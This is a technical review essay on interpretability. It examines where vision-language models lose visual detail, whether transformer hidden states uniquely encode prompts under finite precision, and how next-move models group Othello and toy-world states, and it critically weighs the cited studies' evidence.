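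Their main argument for blaming the encoder is that, across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated at more than 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models that use a CLIP encoder. But nine patterns are a small sample, and the correlation could have another cause. Like CLIP, the connector and the language model learn about pictures largely from text that people or programs wrote about them. If that text seldom mentions direction, the language model has few chances to learn to use direction, even when the encoder supplies it.

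The similarity threshold is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kang and colleagues cite earlier findings that CLIP's vectors occupy a small part of the available space, so a cosine of 0.95 doesn't indicate the same degree of similarity under CLIP as under DINOv2. The two vectors in each pair still differ, so the pictures are at worst barely separated. The search compared one vector for each whole picture, whereas LLaVA's language model receives 576 patch vectors, which may differ much more.

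Kang and colleagues prove, for an idealised version of CLIP, that a space which represents basic content correctly cannot also represent which attribute belongs to which object, where things are, or negation. The proof starts from a picture of two objects. Its vector must be roughly the sum of the objects' separate vectors to be close to both and far from all others, and a sum doesn't record which object was on the left. Kang and colleagues then gave a small network the similarity of every image patch to every caption token, computed by a pre-trained CLIP. This improved results on a range of benchmarks, so the patch vectors hold detail that a comparison of whole-picture vectors misses.

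*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that LLaVA models classified pictures much better than their CLIP-type encoder alone when the candidate categories were hard for the encoder to tell apart. In one case, the improvement was over 20% on three test sets. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) suggests that this happens because cosine similarity picks up only features that the vectors encode linearly, while a language model can also extract non-linear ones.

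### How much the connector loses

Even if the encoder keeps a detail, the connector might lose it. Li, Tang and colleagues measured this in two ways.

One test measured how many of each picture's nearest neighbours among the encoder's vectors were still its nearest neighbours after the vectors passed through the connector. If two of three remain, the overlap is 67%. The overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, with a maximum of 61.6%, and about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

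However, a connector can change an image's nearest neighbours without losing information. Take the points A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 1), and multiply every second coordinate by ten. A's nearest neighbour changes from C to B, but dividing by ten recovers the original points exactly. Of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL had its neighbours changed most by the connector, yet only its vectors became more useful in a search for pictures of the same bird species. The share of queries with a correct result in the top five rose from 11.7% before the connector to 26.4% after it for Qwen2.5-VL, but fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2.

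For the second measure, Li, Tang and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output. A large error suggests that the connector lost information about that patch. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and the patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest errors.

The correlations the paper reports are weak, although it claims that such errors "reliably predict" where models struggle. The correlation between a picture's reconstruction error and the quality of its caption was about −0.1 for LLaVA, −0.2 for Idefics2 and zero for Qwen2.5-VL. On questions from blind and partially sighted people, LLaVA did worse when the error was in the patches that contained the answer, as one would expect if the connector had lost the answer. Idefics2 did worse wherever the error was, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear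 pattern.

Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a lossy connector from a reconstruction network that failed to learn. In their own comparison on the same LLaVA vectors, a transformer had an average error of 0.24, while another kind of network had 0.05. They used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, the two models with the largest errors, so part of the apparent loss may come from the choice of network.

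### Details the language model leaves unused

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer about a visual illusion even after the picture is edited to remove the illusion. The paper lists tangled visual representations and a language model biased toward familiar answers among the possible causes. Telling these two apart requires reading the encoder's output directly.

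Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, did this for six tasks that need no background knowledge. In one, the first picture has a dot on it, the second has four labelled dots, and the task is to find the dot that marks the same spot. To read the encoder, they compared the patch vectors at the dots and picked the most similar. They then put the question in words to a full model with the same encoder, and again with a blank picture. These are the results with CLIP as the encoder:

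| Task | Encoder read directly | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same spot in two photographs | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Matching art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

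In five of the six tasks, seeing the picture improved the full model's score by no more than about two points. The gap between the encoder and the full model was even wider with DINOv2. The full model found the same spot in two photographs 17.0% of the time, compared with 81.9% when DINOv2 was read directly.

The comparison favours the encoder somewhat. The direct reading used the positions of the dots and a method suited to the task, including a network trained specifically for depth. The full model had to find the dots, read their labels and work out what to compare, so a low score might reflect trouble with the format as well as unused information.

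Fu and colleagues found that the same direct readings generally still worked on the vectors after the connector and through most layers of the language model, so the information had not disappeared on the way. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples barely helped. They then trained the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest gains on most tasks and increased attention to the dots and labels. The encoder stayed fixed during that training, so the language model must already have been receiving usable information.

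In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced a similar failure inside the language model. They paired normal pictures with copies edited to change a familiar count, for example an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the familiar number for both pictures.

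Probes showed that the model often had the right number available. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer (62.5% for the 7B version), a probe at some middle layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%. In later layers, the familiar count replaced the true one.

Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers affect the answer. While the model processed the normal picture, they replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. They measured how far this moved the model's preference from the familiar count towards the true one. Replacing early states had almost no effect. The shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the output. Replacing the final state has the same effect as showing the model the edited picture,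 so 0.301 is the edit's full average effect on that preference. This was too small to change most answers.

Zhang's study covers more models but supports a narrower conclusion. He blurred the part of the picture each question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They hardly changed on 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. For 83 of these cases, probes on the encoders of six models distinguished blurred from clean pictures 72% to 79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11%.

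Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But a useless probe would be right half the time and still produce a gap of about 39 to 48 points. Detecting blur is also different from detecting the answer. A blurred photograph often still shows which way a dog is facing, in which case the answer should stay the same. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B made fewer errors on the questions where its output changed least. Zhou and colleagues' probes are better evidence because they read off the answer itself.

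The encoder may still cause some failures. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) probed frozen encoders for depth and the direction surfaces face. DINOv2 encoded both, while CLIP did very poorly. Fu and colleagues could still use CLIP to tell which of two objects was closer, perhaps because that requires only rough depth information.

The two diagnoses also rest on different examples. Tong and colleagues selected pictures that CLIP places close together, whereas Fu and colleagues chose tasks that encoders were already known to do well on. One could test whether the patch vectors keep the details that distinguish CLIP-blind pairs by training a probe to read direction or count from them and applying it to the pairs that models fail. Success would show that the detail is there, but failure would be less conclusive, because the detail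 might be present in a form the probe can't read.

### Repairs to the encoder and the language model

Tong and colleagues added DINOv2's vectors to CLIP's. With a mixture of 75% DINOv2, LLaVA's score on MMVP rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the visual tokens of the two encoders avoided this drop and gave an MMVP score of 16.7%. The better-trained LLaVA-1.5 gained less, from 24.7% to 28.0%.

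Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead retrained CLIP's image encoder in *un²CLIP*. They used unCLIP, which generates pictures from CLIP's vector for a whole picture. If the vector doesn't specify which way an animal is facing, the generated picture may show it facing the wrong way. They kept the generator fixed and adjusted the encoder so that the generator could reconstruct the original more accurately from the encoder's vectors. Fixing the generator also encourages the new vectors to stay compatible with CLIP's text encoder.

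On the caption-matching test, this raised CLIP's score from 26 to 44 of 135 pairs. In the same version of CLIP, however, the score for orientation fell from two pairs to none. The drop is small, but it shows that the repair did not fix CLIP's problem with orientation.

With the new encoder, LLaVA-1.5 answered 47 of the 150 pairs in MMVP correctly, up from 37. DIVA, an earlier repair method that also uses an image generator, brought LLaVA-1.5 to the same 47 pairs, although its encoder matched only 35 pairs in the caption test. The new encoder's better result in the caption test therefore didn't give LLaVA-1.5 a higher MMVP score than DIVA did.

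When Li, Zhao and colleagues trained the generator along with the encoder, the reconstructions became slightly more accurate, but the caption-matching score dropped from 44 pairs to 37. The vectors had moved away from the space that the text encoder uses. This is the difference between information and usable information that Xu and colleagues describe. It makes the evidence from repairs harder to interpret, because a new encoder that helps may have added a missing detail or only made an existing one easier to read. The chart study gives the second explanation for its own improved version of CLIP.

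Repairs to the language side can work without changing the encoder. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the regions that matter for the question, then mask the picture to highlight them. This method needs no training, and it improved accuracy in four families of models. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely make up for deliberately weakened image vectors, so it can take over some of the work of interpreting a picture. Fu and colleagues gained more from training the language model than from training the other parts, but they did this to locate the fault and do not recommend training on each task as a general solution.

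## Whether a transformer's hidden states keep the whole prompt

In a text-only language model, the next token depends on the prompt only through the final hidden state at the last position, a vector whose length is the same for a one-word prompt and a whole book. In 2025, researchers proved that in exact arithmetic, different prompts almost never produce the same state. A year earlier, another team had proved that certain long prompts produce states so close together that ordinary rounding merges them. The two results are compatible because the 2025 proof guarantees only that the distance between two states is above zero, and that distance can still be too small to use.

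### Why exact collisions almost never happen

Nikolaou and colleagues consider a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models. Its parameters start at random values, which training then adjusts. They prove that, with probability one, no two different prompts within the length limit have the same hidden state at the last token, either before training or after any finite number of training steps.

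The proof relies on the network's smoothness. Nearly every operation in a transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point. Examples include exponentials and common activation functions such as GELU and tanh. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so the last-token state is a real-analytic function of the parameters.

For any two prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the parameters are θ. D is real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. For example, if a network with a single parameter gives one prompt the state θ² and the other the state 2θ, the states coincide only at θ = 0 and θ = 2, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of hitting either value.

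D isn't zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the parameters separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, the network can pass the last token's embedding and position straight through. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can make the last position draw almost entirely on the first token that differs. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameter settings at which any pair collides still have zero volume in total.

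The probability of a collision stays at zero after every training step. Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. This map can stretch and bend regions of parameter space, but it is locally reversible almost everywhere, so it can't flatten a region that has volume into a set with zero volume.

This argument assumes real numbers with infinitely many digits. Von Strauss (2025) gives a later version of the proof in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* and points out that computers keep parameters on a finite grid, where the argument about volume no longer strictly applies. The argument also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between hidden states. In the one-parameter example, θ = 2.0000001 separates the two codes by only about 0.0000002.

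### Searching for collisions and recovering prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, which took about 5 billion comparisons. They found no collisions in any of the six models. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the two closest states were 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

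They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and again found no collisions. The paper reports over 343 billion pairs for each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary, but GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, so its total must be smaller.

Given these searches, collisions between ordinary prompts are very unlikely, but the evidence is weaker for unusual prompts. A random sample of web pages contains few pairs that differ only in the length of a long repetitive run, and the second search varied only the last token, which affects the last state most directly.

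The same team used the theorem to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then does the same for the second token, given the first, and so on. A 20-token prompt in GPT-2 takes at most about a million trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

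Each step has to find only one unknown token from a vector of hundreds of numbers, so the experiment confirms that a state identifies the latest token once the earlier ones are known. It doesn't show that anyone can recover a whole prompt from a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues consider this possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) incorrectly describes SIPIT as working from the last state alone. The weaker result is still serious for privacy, because a company that stores the states at all positions is in effect storing its users' text.

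### How repetitive prompts come close together

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that attention works by averaging. An attention head gives each position a weight, the weights add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the positions' vectors. A longer prompt therefore leaves less weight for each position.

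Suppose a prompt consists of a zero followed by n ones, and an attention head gives every position the same weight. If each token contributes its own value, the head outputs their average, n/(n + 1). In exact arithmetic, this average is different for every n. But many models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/256 apart. The averages for 18 and 19 ones are about 0.947 and 0.950, which both round to 243/256, so a later step that receives only this number computes the same result for both prompts.

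Barbero and colleagues prove a more general version for whole transformers. They compare a prompt with a copy that repeats its last token once more. Assuming that information about position fades to nothing with distance, they show that the final-layer states of the two prompts' last tokens become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. At some length, rounding makes the two states equal, and the model can no longer give different answers when asked how many tokens each prompt contains.

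In one experiment, Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, had to count the 1s in sequences that differed by a single 1. At about fifty 1s, the difference between the model's final states for two such sequences was already near the limit of machine precision. The difference shrank more slowly with sequence length when the digits were random. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

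They also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading model of 2024. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of ones that ended in a zero, Gemini began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. Warning it that the answer was not necessarily a one also helped considerably, but zero was always the right answer, so the warning may only have made Gemini more likely to guess zero. In counting tasks, errors grew quickly with length, and Gemini's most frequent answer by far was 100.

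To explain why early digits are easier, Barbero and colleagues count the routes information can take through the network. At each layer, information can stay at its position or move to a later one. With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the final state at the last position, and only one from the last token. A second theorem shows that the total weight of a token's routes limits its influence on the final state. This is only an upper limit, so an early token may still have little influence.

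The counting and copying errors are consistent with the collapse theorem, but the evidence that collapse caused them is weak. The hidden-state measurements come from Gemma and the errors from Gemini, and a model can miscount for many other reasons.

### Later tests of repetition

*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that repetitive text was still causing errors in October 2026. Frontier models that copy random strings almost perfectly sometimes fail badly on strings with long runs of the same letter, either stopping early or writing far too much. The paper explains this by how transformers copy rather than by collapse. They often search the prompt for the text they have just written, then write whatever followed it there. A few letters are enough to find the place in a random string, but in a run of a thousand a's every place looks the same.

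The paper's remedy is a position code that works at very low precision. It records the remainders when an offset is divided by several primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, for example, offset 52 has the remainders 1, 2 and 3, and no other offset below 105 has the same three. The network never has to distinguish more than seven values at once, which is possible even with coarse rounding.

How much information rounding destroys therefore depends on the encoding. The average in the earlier example also distinguishes more counts if the zero contributes 1 and each one contributes 0. With n ones, the average is then 1/(n + 1). Because bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, neighbouring counts stay distinct up to about 180 ones instead of 18.

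A model's hidden states can also contain a count that the model fails to output. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models a list that repeated the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. Two answered correctly. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Probes trained on lists of 3 to 15 words could still read the correct count from the hidden states, even in the layers where the wrong answer formed.

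Replacing the spaces between the words with commas corrected two of the three failing models. Barbero and colleagues recommend commas because they keep hidden states distinct, but here the count was readable without them, so the commas must have helped in some other way.

Venkatesh concludes that a block in one late layer overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Switching the block off did change the answer, but two details weaken the conclusion. Each probe had only 13 lists, in which the count rises in step with the position of the last token, so a probe could succeed by reading the position. Also, when Venkatesh read off the top-ranked number at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B, it was 12 just before the block, which changed it to 8. The correct count was among the top candidates but did not rank first.

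*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested the related theory that repetition draws a text-to-speech model's states towards a fixed point until nothing can recover the count. If so, differences between states should shrink with each repetition. In the five models tested, the difference that grew most over one repetition grew by a factor of between 21 and 348, depending on the model. So differences don't shrink in every direction, but they could still shrink in the direction that encodes the count. The count did become hard to read from the states at 48 to 128 repetitions. In one model a probe did no better than a constant guess, and in two others no better than a probe that knew only the length of the audio.

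### How much rounding the states can take

For any set of prompts, von Strauss defines the margin as the smallest distance between any two of their hidden states. He proves that all the states stay distinct if each one moves by less than half the margin. If two states are 10 apart and each moves by 4, they are still at least 2 apart, but if each moves by 5, they can meet.

Rounding every number to the nearest multiple of δ moves each number by at most δ/2, and a vector of d numbers by at most √d · δ/2. Rounding is therefore safe if

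δ < margin / √d

With 4,096 numbers, √d is 64. The closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, so any step below 0.0097 is safe for that pair. A coarser step is usually safe too, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which every number moves as far as it can in the direction that brings the pair together.

Von Strauss computed the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 film reviews and web texts, then rounded them. At 8 bits per number, no two states became identical. At 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values for each number, 1,713 pairs became identical, most of them in the deeper layers. He used a single scale for each layer, so a few extreme values could make the rounding coarser than necessary. On the other hand, he rounded the states only after the network had finished, so the test leaves out the errors that build up when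 each layer works with rounded input.

Rounding a model's hidden states reduces the number of values they can take, which can merge them directly. Rounding the weights instead produces a slightly different network, whose states can still take as many values as before. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models, and the smallest distance between states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. They had rounded only the weights, so these results don't rule out collisions from rounding the states.

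Von Strauss also reports that each differing token moves the states less in longer prompts. This is partly because the measure divides the distance between two states by the number of positions where the prompts differ. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at almost every position, so the result is small even if their states are as far apart as those of short texts. The margin itself, adjusted for the size of the vectors, hardly changed with length.

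Ordinary prompts seem to produce hidden states that differ by more than a tiny amount. Bell added 1,536 forms of random noise to hidden states and had an attacker try to pick out the original prompt from a list. No form of noise both hid the prompt moderately well and kept the model's predictions moderately good. Enough noise does hide the prompt, though. A method that recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean states recovered none after Bell added noise designed to hide them.

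Two states can still be far apart in ways that barely affect the next token, so distance is a poor guide to what a model uses. Bell measured how closely the directions in which different prompts' states differ match the directions in which a small change most affects the prediction. Five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77, where 1 means that the two patterns match.

### How many prompts one vector can distinguish

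Finite precision also sets a limit that no amount of training can remove. A last-token state with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it takes about 17 bits to specify one token of an arbitrary prompt. Beyond roughly 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. The same calculation gives these limits for other models, again at 16 bits per number:

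| Model | Numbers in a state | Vocabulary | Longest prompts that could all have different states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50,257 | about 790 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | about 4,380 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | about 3,860 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 128,256 | about 7,720 tokens |

GPT-2 accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000, so both can receive prompts well beyond what a single hidden state can store at finite precision. This doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, because the theorem treats hidden states as vectors of real numbers, which can hold unlimited information.

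Most possible prompts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write. Real text is far more predictable, so an ideal code needs fewer bits per token for it. At 4 bits per token, for example, the same 65,536 bits could hold about 16,000 tokens. But nobody trains language models to pack prompts into their last state, so that state may hold far fewer.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compares a limit of this kind with what models can do. Suppose a model can't tell numbers apart if they differ by less than ε, and all its vectors lie within a distance r of zero. Then m input vectors of d numbers each can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs, so the length of text that m vectors can specify grows at most in proportion to m.

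Researchers froze a model's weights and searched for input vectors that made it reproduce a chosen text word for word. For a given number of vectors, this worked up to a certain text length and quickly failed beyond it. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The theoretical limit was 8 to 20 times the length the models reached, and still 5 to 11 times that length after the researchers accounted for models using only part of the available space and some tokens taking up much more of it than others. Models could reproduce longer texts when the texts came from books than when they were random strings, as one would expect if real text needs fewer bits. The experiment measures how much text a model can recover from specially chosen vectors, which may be more than it stores in its own hidden states when it reads a prompt.

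Meyer and colleagues also use finite precision to explain why models they trained to copy strings of up to 50 symbols fail abruptly on longer ones. This explanation is much less convincing. Their limit for prompts of any length is roughly (1 + 4r/ε)^d tokens, which has more than 3,000 digits for 768 16-bit numbers. A limit that large can't explain failures on strings that fit into a model's context window. The models more likely failed because they weren't trained on longer strings.

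Even when the last hidden state can't identify the whole prompt, the model can normally still draw on attention data kept for every earlier position, unless the system compresses or deletes that data to save memory. The data grows with the prompt. A 10,000-token prompt produces 10,000 hidden states in every layer, each with thousands of numbers, although each token adds only about 17 bits of new input.

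The last state therefore needs to contain only what matters for the next token. When a model copies a long report, that state has to contain the model's place in the report and the next word, and the model can look up the rest later. Questions about a total are harder because the answer depends on tokens throughout the prompt but has to come from one state. A model can avoid much of this difficulty by counting step by step and writing down intermediate results, which it can then look up.

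### What a failed probe shows

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". In exact arithmetic, this is true of anything the prompt's tokens determine. If every prompt has its own state, a large enough table could list the right answer for each state.

An inversion can fail because the search misses the right tokens. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different method from SIPIT and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's states at every position. When they doubled the number of search steps and checked five times as many candidate tokens, the rate rose to 97.5%. Most of the remaining mistakes involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens.

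But the conclusion doesn't hold for every model that people run. Rounding to 4 bits merged 1,713 pairs of states in von Strauss's test, and by the counting argument, some long enough prompts must share a state at any fixed precision. If a probe fails to tell such prompts apart, the information is missing from the state. The same is true of differences that the tokenizer removed before the network received the text, such as accents in uncased BERT.

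The theorem also reveals little about what a model has learned, because it applies equally to a network with random parameters. In exact arithmetic, an untrained network's hidden states identify every prompt, so they determine whether a sentence is grammatical or a sum is correct, even though the network can't use either fact. Training changes how easily later steps can read a distinction, and Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information captures this change.

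A simple probe can help show whether the model can use a distinction that its hidden state contains. If a linear probe fails on a middle layer, this shows little about the model's output, because later layers may still be able to work out the answer. A failure on the final layer shows more, because the model normalises the last state and then computes every token's score in a single linear step. If a distinction isn't linearly readable there, the model has little chance of expressing it in the next token, even if the exact state still contains it.

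## Models that group board positions with the same legal moves

A model that predicts the next move in a game has to track which moves are legal, and many different positions allow the same legal moves. In 2025, researchers reported that such models tend to treat these positions alike when they learn a new task. Other researchers can read almost the whole board from the hidden states of similar models. Both findings can be true, because a model may compute the position in its middle layers and pass only part of it to the output.

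### Five positions, three sets of moves

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple world with five positions in a row. A piece starts at position 1, and each token moves it one step left (L), one step right (R) or leaves it in place. The model receives only the sequence of moves and learns to predict the next move.

| Position | Legal next moves |
|---|---|
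| 1 | stay, R |
| 2, 3 or 4 | L, stay, R |
| 5 | L, stay |

The world has five states, but grouping them by their legal moves gives only three classes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues call this grouping the next-token partition. Each move in the training sequences is chosen at random from the legal moves, so the best prediction at positions 2, 3 and 4 is one third for each move, and telling the three positions apart doesn't improve it.

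Training may even push their codes together. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised network that can give each context any vector. After long training, contexts that can be followed by the same set of tokens have vectors that point in almost the same direction. Training has to keep lowering the scores of tokens that never follow a context to bring their probabilities close to zero, and this push eventually makes up most of the context's vector. The push is the same for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens. A smaller component still depends on how often each possible token follows, but those frequencies are also equal at positions 2, 3 and 4.

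The vectors in the final layer of a four-layer transformer closely matched the theory's prediction in a test using simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens.

### Why legal play still requires the position

The three classes are not enough to determine which moves will be legal later. Suppose a system records only that the piece is in the middle, and the next move is L. A piece at position 2 reaches the end, where another L is illegal, while a piece at position 3 or 4 stays in the middle. The sequence L L therefore distinguishes position 2 from the other two, and R R distinguishes position 4 from position 3.

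In any world with finitely many states, once duplicate states are removed, any two different states differ in at least one legal continuation, although it may be a long one. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that is exactly right about which next tokens are legal after every sequence is also right about all longer continuations.

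A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without tracking the board. The researchers give the example of a game with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted legal turns nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by their outputs contained physically impossible streets, and their route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

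A transformer can track the position accurately and still produce a coarse output because it has access to all earlier moves at every step. In the five-position world, it can compute the position each time as 1 plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, use it to find the legal moves, and then discard it, since the last hidden state needs to contain only what matters for the next token. A recurrent network carries a single state from step to step, so it has to keep the position in that state. This may be why recurrent networks did better than transformers when Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what models had learned about the line.

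### The inductive bias probe

That test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and collect its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from the same pretrained model each time. A state that never occurs in the examples has no right answer, so they compare the predictions with one another.

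Write φ(X) for the state that a sequence X leads to, and m(X) for the model's prediction after fine-tuning. The two measures are:

R-IB = P( m(X) = m(X′) | φ(X) = φ(X′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(X) = m(X′) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) )

R-IB measures how often two sequences that lead to the same state get the same prediction. D-IB measures how often two sequences that lead to different states get different predictions. Both are averages over pairs of sequences and over labellings.

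Here is an invented example with four sequences on the line and four labellings:

| Labelling | R (position 2) | R R L (position 2) | R R (position 3) | R R R R (position 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences that lead to position 2 always agree, so R-IB is 1. Of the five pairs of sequences that lead to different positions, the two with positions 2 and 3 always agree, and the three that include position 5 agree half the time. The average agreement is (1 + 1 + ½ + ½ + ½)/5 = 0.7, so D-IB is 0.3.

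Even a perfect model would reach only 0.5, because two different states get the same random label half the time. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the rescaling is linear, the D-IB of 0.3 becomes 0.6. But the example's D-IB is 0 among pairs with the same legal moves and 1 among pairs with different legal moves, so this model has learned the three classes instead of the five positions.

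Neither R-IB nor D-IB is enough alone, because a model that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses separately for each sequence has a perfect D-IB.

The real transformer played legally on the line 100% of the time, but its R-IB was 0.483 and its D-IB 0.677. D-IB was 0.626 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.710 for other pairs. So the model tended somewhat to group positions by their legal moves, but it was far from merging them, which would have given a D-IB of 0 for pairs with the same legal moves. Its low R-IB is a different fault, because a model that used the three classes consistently would always give the same prediction to sequences that lead to the same position.

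### Othello boards

The main test used Othello, a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Many discs can be either colour without affecting which moves are legal.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. After pretraining, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. The table gives the rescaled D-IB for each network, including an untrained version that started the new tasks with random parameters. An LSTM is a recurrent network, and the two Mamba designs also carry a running state forward.

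| Network | Untrained | Pretrained | Pretrained, same legal moves | Pretrained, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.990 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.843 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.929 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Pretraining lowered D-IB in every case. For four of the networks, this may be partly a side effect of more consistent predictions. The untrained RNN, for example, had a D-IB of 0.990 but an R-IB of only 0.228, so its predictions were inconsistent even for identical boards. The transformer is the clearest case of lost distinctions, because its R-IB stayed at about 0.70 while its D-IB fell from 0.843 to 0.624. If the rescaling is linear, the transformer gave two different boards the same prediction about 69% of the time after pretraining and 58% without it.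 The ideal is 50%.

The last two columns support the idea that the networks group boards by legal moves, since every network distinguished boards less well when their legal moves were the same. But this grouping explains very little of the overall drop. The pretrained score is an average over both kinds of pair, and it almost equals the score for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves can make up at most about 1% of the pairs. Most of the pairs that the transformer failed to distinguish therefore had different legal moves.

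Shared discs may also contribute to the gap between the two columns. Boards with the same legal moves probably have many discs in common, so even an untrained network might treat them alike. The published split covers only pretrained networks, so it can't rule this out. All the test sequences came from 210 ten-move openings that lead to the same board, so the results may not apply to later stages of the game.

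The transformer could still recover the distinctions with more labelled examples. Raising the number from 100 to 500 increased its D-IB to 0.853 but lowered its R-IB to 0.578. Pretraining also helped all five networks with tasks that depend on the board. One task was to say which colour had more discs, which can't be worked out from the legal moves alone. The transformer was right 95.6% of the time with pretraining and 75.4% without.

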